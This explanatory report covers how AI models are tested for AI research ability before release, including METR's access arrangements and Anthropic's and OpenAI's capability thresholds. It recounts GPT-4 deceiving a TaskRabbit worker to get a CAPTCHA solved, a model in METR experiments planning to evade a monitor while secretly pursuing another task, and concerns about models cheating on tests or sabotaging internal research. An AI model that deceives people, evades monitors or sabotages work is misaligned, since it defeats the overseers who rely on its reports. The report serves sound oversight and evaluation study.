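# Testing AI models for AI research ability before release, and how outside evaluators such as METR get access

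## What is tested, by whom, and why before release

AI research capability, which companies usually call "AI R&D capability", is how well an AI model can do AI research and engineering. Leading developers test new models for it because a model that is good at this work could speed up the development of its successors. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but some have also brought in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety arguments. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done such work since 2023. Testing done before the public can use a model is called pre-deployment evaluation.

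### The work of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to try first. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which for large ones means spreading the load over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes intervening by hand. Then they analyse the results and use them to come up with the next ideas. The experiments need compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips.

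Building and testing a research idea takes far more resources than coming up with it, according to *AIM* (2026), a paper on how automated researchers should manage their ideas, and the test results can be noisy. Picking bad ideas wastes compute, so judging what to try is a skill separate from coding. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill, called research taste, on its own. In its eight tasks, the model under test only proposes experiments and interprets their results, while a fixed coding agent does all the programming. At least two human experts attempt each task with the same agent and the same limits on compute and time, and the model is scored on how efficiently it uses compute compared with the experts.

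Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. They also think it is unclear how far a good score translates into real productivity. A second term, AI research acceleration, therefore refers to how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI systems do part of the research. A very capable model might accelerate research only a little if researchers have to wait for chips. Outsiders can measure capability by giving the model tasks, but most evidence of acceleration is in the company's own records, such as those showing how researchers spend their time and how compute is used.

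### Why developers treat it as a danger

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, explains the worry in detail. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic. As models take over research tasks, the developer in effect gains a larger and faster staff. That staff builds a better model, which enlarges the staff again. The paper estimates that once models do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If this loop squeezed years of advances into months or less, the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

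Whether the loop would accelerate depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. This number compares how fast research labour would grow, once AI does all of the research, with how fast new improvements become harder to find. Progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

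The estimates of r rest on limited historical data and a simplified model. The length of training runs, which can take three months or more, could also get in the way of an explosion. Compute may be the harder limit. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which is an open question, the little data available suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. The paper concludes that an explosion is possible, and that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one but are probably approaching it. It cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

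Speed would be dangerous because safeguards take time. In an example from the same paper, AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety research may also be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. They describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review and by depriving researchers of the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and can work under continuous monitoring that people would not accept. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that a company or state with a much faster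 research effort could outgrow the institutions that now hold it in check.

A model can be used for AI research without being released to the public. The first people to use it this way are the developer's own staff. Use of a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, and it often happens before release or without one. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the customer. Such testing does little about theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), secret misuse by an employee, or a model that sabotages research during internal use. METR still considered pre-deployment testing probably necessary, but wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. This timing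 matters more for automated AI research than for most other dangers, because by the public launch the model may already have done the work that people are worried about.

### Frameworks and the if-then rule

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. Each company has its own name for it, but the underlying idea is a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) illustrates this with an example about weapons of mass destruction. The developer names a "tripwire" capability and promises extra protections if a model reaches it. This avoids burdensome precautions for models that lack the capability.

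For AI research, the rule has four steps. First, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further review. This could be, for example, the ability to do a junior researcher's job unaided. Second, the developer chooses tests that should show when a model is getting close to the threshold, such as research tasks that skilled people have also attempted. Third, if the model reaches the threshold, the promised safeguards become required, for instance tighter security around the weights. Fourth, the developer goes ahead if the safeguards are in place, and otherwise holds back the release or stops development.

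Each step can fail. If a test doesn't draw out a model's full capability, it can miss that the model has reached the threshold, so many developers commit in their frameworks to drawing it out, which evaluators call elicitation. The threshold may also describe an ability, such as doing a whole job, that no set of short tasks can measure. The usual safeguard against misuse is to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. This safeguard fits AI research badly because the developer's own researchers want the model's help with it, so the developer is unlikely to train the model to refuse them.

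METR put the idea forward in 2023, and the first such policy appeared in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had detailed policies before the AI summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories, who set their own risk thresholds, agreed to publish how they assess risks and which risks they would find intolerable. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

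Four more companies joined later. The 2025 edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found twelve published frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six listed automated AI research among the threats they cover: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic. Meta's framework mentioned it as something that could enhance a model's other capabilities.

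### METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for a different danger, the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight without help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls the wider set of skills "autonomous replication and adaptation". Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that the models could not carry out plans for gaining resources and evading oversight, though they had some success with parts of them, such as browsing the internet and getting people to do things for them. She called the testing insufficient for many reasons. OpenAI had supplied several early versions of GPT-4, but ARC could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and it never had the version OpenAI released.

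In a well-known episode from those tests, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* later explained that the researchers had let humans help the agent when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, to explore abilities just beyond the models of the time. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone than it might seem.

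The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR that December. In May 2024, according to METR's *Updates*, it was recruiting engineers for a new project on AI research tests. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to go beyond single models and assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Donations fund most of its work, and donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use, and it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.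 Barnes disclosed in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several labs maintain this free access even when no evaluation is under way. Companies can therefore still withhold models that METR needs for its work.

METR counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and xAI has also supplied access and tokens. METR marks twelve of the fifteen reports on its list of model evaluations as partnerships and three as having no company involvement.

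| Developer's part | Models, with the date of METR's report |
|---|---|
| Partnership with OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), o1-preview (September 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
| Partnership with Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original version (October 2024), Claude 3.7 (April 2025), Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
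| Partnership, models from both companies in one report | GPT-4 and Claude (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (January 2025) |
| No company involvement | DeepSeek-V3 (February 2025), DeepSeek-R1 (March 2025), DeepSeek and Qwen models (June 2025) |

Every partnership report concerns OpenAI or Anthropic. The three independent reports cover Chinese models, which METR tested after release. The list leaves out some smaller exercises, including capability measurements of Claude Opus 4.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. "Partnership" is a loose term, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did not intend to audit any company or provide meaningful oversight.

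### Kinds of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer gives it. The most basic kind, called black-box access, is an ordinary programming interface (API), through which the tester sends requests and gets answers as a paying customer would. In 2024, Google gave outside groups a version of this access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks. They could also turn down the safety filters or switch them off, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

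When a model refuses a task, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to do the task or was trained to decline it. Some developers therefore provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Access to fine-tuning also lets evaluators check whether a little extra training would bring out more ability.

Testers' access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, also varies. They may see it raw, summarised or not at all. In METR's 2025 experiments, automated monitors that could read the reasoning were highly effective at catching a model secretly working on a different problem, provided that problem was hard enough to need reasoning. This was mainly because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading the monitor. A summary might leave out such a passage. The raw text also helps testers spot cheating, which here means raising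 a test score by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task.

To study acceleration, or how closely a company watches its own agents, evaluators need access to the company as well as its models: internal documents, usage figures, and interviews in which staff can explain how they work and what the documents leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers supplied such non-public information along with their most capable internal models. In the closest arrangement, an evaluator works inside the company, with a desk and an account on its systems. METR staff have spent three weeks at a time testing the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI.

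Closer access brings more secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have reason to ask for this care because attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer may also hold a redaction right, an agreed power to remove non-public information from the evaluator's published report.

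### Scores and documents

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds a stated share of the time, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need to do the task. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Time horizons and capabilities indexes don't measure acceleration directly, only capability, although a sudden steepening of the trend from one model to the next could be a sign of acceleration.

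Developers describe their own tests and results mainly in a system card, the document that accompanies a model. Anthropic also periodically publishes a Risk Report, in which it argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, including models it uses only internally. An outside evaluator may contribute a few paragraphs to a system card, publish its own report, or review the developer's argument without testing the model.

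## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The original version had no threshold for AI research. Its autonomy threshold concerned a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, the danger that METR's earliest tests had looked for. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in 2024 and split it in two in 2025. In 2026 it removed the lower threshold and reworded the upper one three times.

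### One threshold, then two

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. A model would reach its new threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A model at the threshold would need at least the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard on Anthropic's scale of safeguards. This standard is a set of defences against non-state attackers who try to steal the model's weights. Anthropic expected to require more, including a strong argument about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals, but left the details for later.

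Anthropic also set a checkpoint below the threshold, consisting of a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do these by itself, Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out. A model that could do them had not necessarily reached the threshold, but Anthropic then had to start testing for the threshold itself, specify the required safeguards in more detail, update its list of thresholds and report publicly on its progress. Full assessments were due whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. The interval had previously been three months, and Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had overrun it by three days. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason before answering, though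 it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. It required the ASL-3 Security Standard and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

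Anthropic also set a numerical threshold for dramatic acceleration: roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a single year, observed or projected, for the world's most capable model. This is about two years of growth at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Anthropic estimated that in this period the compute behind leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or 35 × 35 over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

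Version 2.2 (May 2025) narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justifies this change for the AI R&D-4 threshold in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), saying that the main danger at that threshold was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the model.

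On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which included much of what an affirmative case would contain. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

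### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It moved the concern with misaligned goals into a new category for AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage, and changed the acceleration threshold to "Automated R&D in key domains". The threshold also formally covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it is easier to assess, it suits the models' strengths, and faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other dangers. A model would meet the working test if it could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

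Readers could take that phrase to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), of 2 April, specified twice the progress. It also dropped the dates and instead compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. It brought back a test of job automation, but set the bar far higher than the entry-level researcher of 2024. A model would now have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers. On its website, Anthropic said the April update was a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it would apply the threshold.

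Under the April wording, AI could meet the threshold without speeding up progress, which Anthropic did not want. If progress would have slowed to less than half its old pace without AI, and AI kept it level, it would be more than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic excluded this case in version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, by adding a comparison with the past. It said the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the accelerating loop described in the last section, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

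### How the current test works

A model can now reach the threshold by substitution or by acceleration. Substitution means Anthropic's models could fully replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.

For acceleration, Anthropic has to estimate three rates at which AI capabilities as a whole improve: the rate it observes or expects now (g), the rate it would expect now without significant help from AI (c), and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly (h). The current rate must be at least double both of the others:

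g ≥ 2 × max(c, h)

If this holds, Anthropic asks whether the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must be one that "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues. The April version required only that it "could" do so.

Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index, still do, and would now rise by only 4 without AI. The April comparison gives 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2. Under the July version, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year, twice its earlier rate. Anthropic argues that whatever is slowing progress may keep cancelling out the help from AI, so there is no reason to expect a runaway. But a company in this position could hand most of its research to AI without reaching the threshold, as long as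 it still needed some of its researchers. It would still face the problem of overseeing research that people no longer do themselves.

Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor, because growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is 3-fold growth in compute and 3-fold improvement in algorithms, which together make 9-fold growth a year. Doubling that rate gives about 81-fold growth a year.

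The historical baseline used to be a public figure, 35-fold a year. Version 3.4 sets neither a number nor a date at which AI's contribution became significant, so Anthropic has to decide where the earlier period ends. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A baseline that ran to the end of 2025 would therefore include progress that AI had helped with, and if that progress was faster, a doubling would be harder to reach.

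### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then delay development and deployment in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not require a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards.

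At this level of capability, Anthropic also plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It reported in April 2026 that it had launched the security projects.

The most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry. They include security that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers, and controls on misuse that apply to everyone at the company, including the chief executive. Anthropic will use them to guide its plans and lobbying, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In 2025, AI R&D-5 required strong security against states, so the threshold's security obligation is now weaker.

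### The promise to stop

The main criticism of version 3.0 is that it withdrew a promise people had relied on. In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place in time. Version 2.1 still required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet ready.

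Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, and if a careful one stops while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

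In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. He is correct, as a footnote in version 2.1 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

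The footnote also weakens the case for the rewrite, because it already covered the situation Anthropic gave as its reason. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless a competitor's recklessness made stopping pointless, while the new one requires it to stop only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful. The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic dropped the old rule just as it was finding AI R&D-4 hard to rule out. On the other hand, the old promise only ever held for as long as the board chose to leave the text alone, and it is better for a company that expects to break a promise to say so beforehand.

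Version 3.0 added a rule that if Anthropic believes the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to what competitors are doing, it must explain this in its Risk Report and compare capabilities and safeguards. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must both approve the report. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but this statement of intent isn't binding.

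### From task suites to a trend line

For years, Anthropic's main evidence on AI research capability was a suite of automated research tasks. These were "rule-out" tests, meaning that a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up research. Anthropic compared the scores with what people could achieve in a given number of hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports results for the tasks that still distinguish recent models.

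| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level chip program | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language model training, easy version | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| The same task, hard version | not given | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
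| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 70% | 85% | 81% | 90% (40 hours) |

Opus 5 fell short of the human mark only on the forecasting and compiler tasks. When models beat the marks on nearly every task, the suite is saturated and can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. It also cannot show that a model has reached it, because passing a set of week-long tasks is not the same as doing a researcher's job. Anthropic still publishes the scores for comparison but no longer bases its decision on them.

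METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that most of the autonomy evaluations were already saturated when Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, and mentions a survey of Anthropic's staff among the evidence. A survey can cover the whole job, including the parts that no automated task tests. Its weakness is that it relies on the opinions of people who work for the developer.

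Anthropic now relies mainly on experience to judge whether a model could replace its staff. Employees used Opus 5 extensively in their work before release, and the company concluded that it did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. Outside testers had noticed a similar gap in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, METR and Epoch AI found that it could rediscover four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine learning research, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It was worse at judging the quality of ideas and testing hypotheses, and it drew overconfident conclusions. The testers had very little time, so these results are a lower bound on its ability.

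To assess acceleration, Anthropic looks at the trend in its capabilities index, the AECI. It fits a straight line to the scores of its most advanced models over time and checks whether newer models' scores rise more steeply. If the rate of progress doubled, the slope would double. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 at 161.3. Both scores are above the line fitted to the models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not think Opus 5 showed any steepening beyond what began with Mythos Preview, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

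The index is too imprecise to detect acceleration early. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, which would make the confidence interval for Opus 5 about six months wide. Establishing a change in slope therefore takes several models in a row, and by then the acceleration has been going on for some time. Anthropic also calculates the index from internal benchmark results, so outsiders cannot recalculate it.

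A steeper line also does not show what caused the faster progress. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not credit AI with the speedup, for reasons listed in *Section 2*. It could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers, and early claims of large contributions from AI had not held up when it investigated them. The trend also reflected earlier models, not the effect of Mythos Preview itself. Researchers' productivity had risen about fourfold, but Anthropic did not expect progress to rise in proportion. That is reasonable if research also depends on compute, as the last section explained, but the decision then depends on a judgement about who deserves credit for which advance.

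To help make this judgement, Anthropic combines internal estimates of productivity with data on how much its staff use AI and how much of its research output AI assists. For Opus 5, it concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but had not produced a sustained doubling of progress. Anthropic would also have expected internal use to jump when Opus 5 arrived if the model were much better at AI research, but it saw no jump. It publishes little of this data, for competitive reasons, so readers of the system card cannot check its explanation for the trend.

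### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A Risk Report must also cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

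Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, so it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The company may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the public learns of the risks.

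The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but since July it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the complete text. Until July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the complete text, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions.

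Anthropic must obtain an external review if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. It must also obtain one whenever the trust asks. Otherwise, review is voluntary, although Anthropic says it is working towards making it a regular practice. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each find that the redactions are significant.

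Version 3.2 of the policy (29 April 2026) gave the trust the power to require a review. The trust can require one for all or part of a report, in public or in private, whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, but it now needs the trust's approval, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The board still decides on changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

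Reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of how these evaluations can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with companies like it. The policy promises them the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide the report's sections among several reviewers, so there may be no reviewer who sees the whole argument. Anthropic expects to give reviewers some time for questions but does not promise them access to the models.

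Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has usually approved the report by then, so the review comes too late to inform that decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details but may otherwise publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also assess the redactions and state whether any of the redacted material matters to their disagreements with the company.

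## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its self-improvement category

OpenAI first published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. That version placed AI research under "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, copy itself and survive on its own. The first revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), made "AI self-improvement" a separate category, meaning an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI tracks this category alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, and each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

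The April 2025 revision still appears to be in force. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, referred readers to the 2025 revision, and the company's November ratings used the same two levels.

### The High and Critical thresholds

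A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had gained "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

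Anthropic's thresholds have usually depended on whether a model could do a researcher's job. OpenAI's High threshold depends on the model's effect on the work of existing researchers, so a model could reach it without being able to replace any of them. To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI has to separate the model's effect from everything else that has changed since 2024, such as the number of chips each researcher can use.

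Critical means that a model is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for "several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

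### How much progress could pass first

OpenAI doesn't say how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months of progress before the lagging indicator is met, and six months would bring 30. Progress would also speed up on the way to the fivefold pace, and that time doesn't count towards the several months.

| Pace, compared with 2024 | Calendar time | Progress, in months at the 2024 pace | Generations of 20 weeks | Lagging indicator met? |
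|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× throughout | 3 months | 15 | about 3 | if three months is enough |
| 5× throughout | 6 months | 30 | 6.5 | if six months is enough |
| Steady rise from 1× to 5× over a year, then 5× for six months | 18 months | 66 | about 14 | if six months is enough |
| 4× throughout | 12 months | 48 | about 10 | no |

In the third case, five and a half years of progress happen in a year and a half. In the last case, the fourfold pace never meets the indicator, however long it continues. On Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute, six months at five times the pace would mean roughly 7,000-fold growth, well above its 2025 threshold of 1,000-fold in a whole year.

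*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post from May 2026, estimates that about three years' worth of progress at the old pace would occur before the threshold is met. That much progress would take seven months at five times the old pace, or one year if the pace rose steadily to that level. The post contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two.

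The leading indicator is meant to catch a dangerous model earlier, so the delay matters only if OpenAI fails to recognise a superhuman research agent when it has one. That could easily happen, because OpenAI doesn't define the term. It could mean an agent that beats the average researcher or the best one, in every part of the work or only in most of it. A model that was superb at writing and running experiments but no better than people at choosing them could speed up research a great deal, and people could still disagree about whether it qualified.

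The same post objects that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or "several months", or given a way to tell whether two steps between models are equivalent. OpenAI's own example gives four weeks as the faster pace, but the public releases of o1-preview and o3 were about 30 weeks apart, and a fifth of that is six weeks. A new model every five weeks could therefore meet the indicator or miss it, depending on which dates OpenAI counted from.

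As a remedy, the post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body do the evaluation. This would take the decision away from the company and tie it to a published measure. But it would require tasks that take skilled people around two months, which are expensive to create and time. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the post.

### What each level requires

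At the High level, the only safeguard specific to self-improvement is a set of security controls, which mainly protect against theft and tampering. They include limits on who can access the models, multi-person approval for critical changes, round-the-clock monitoring for intruders and independent audits. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment. It has no such requirement for self-improvement, although most of the danger from self-improvement comes from internal use. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for a model that is High in any tracked category, so it may still ask for one.

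At the Critical level, the obligations begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them as of April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

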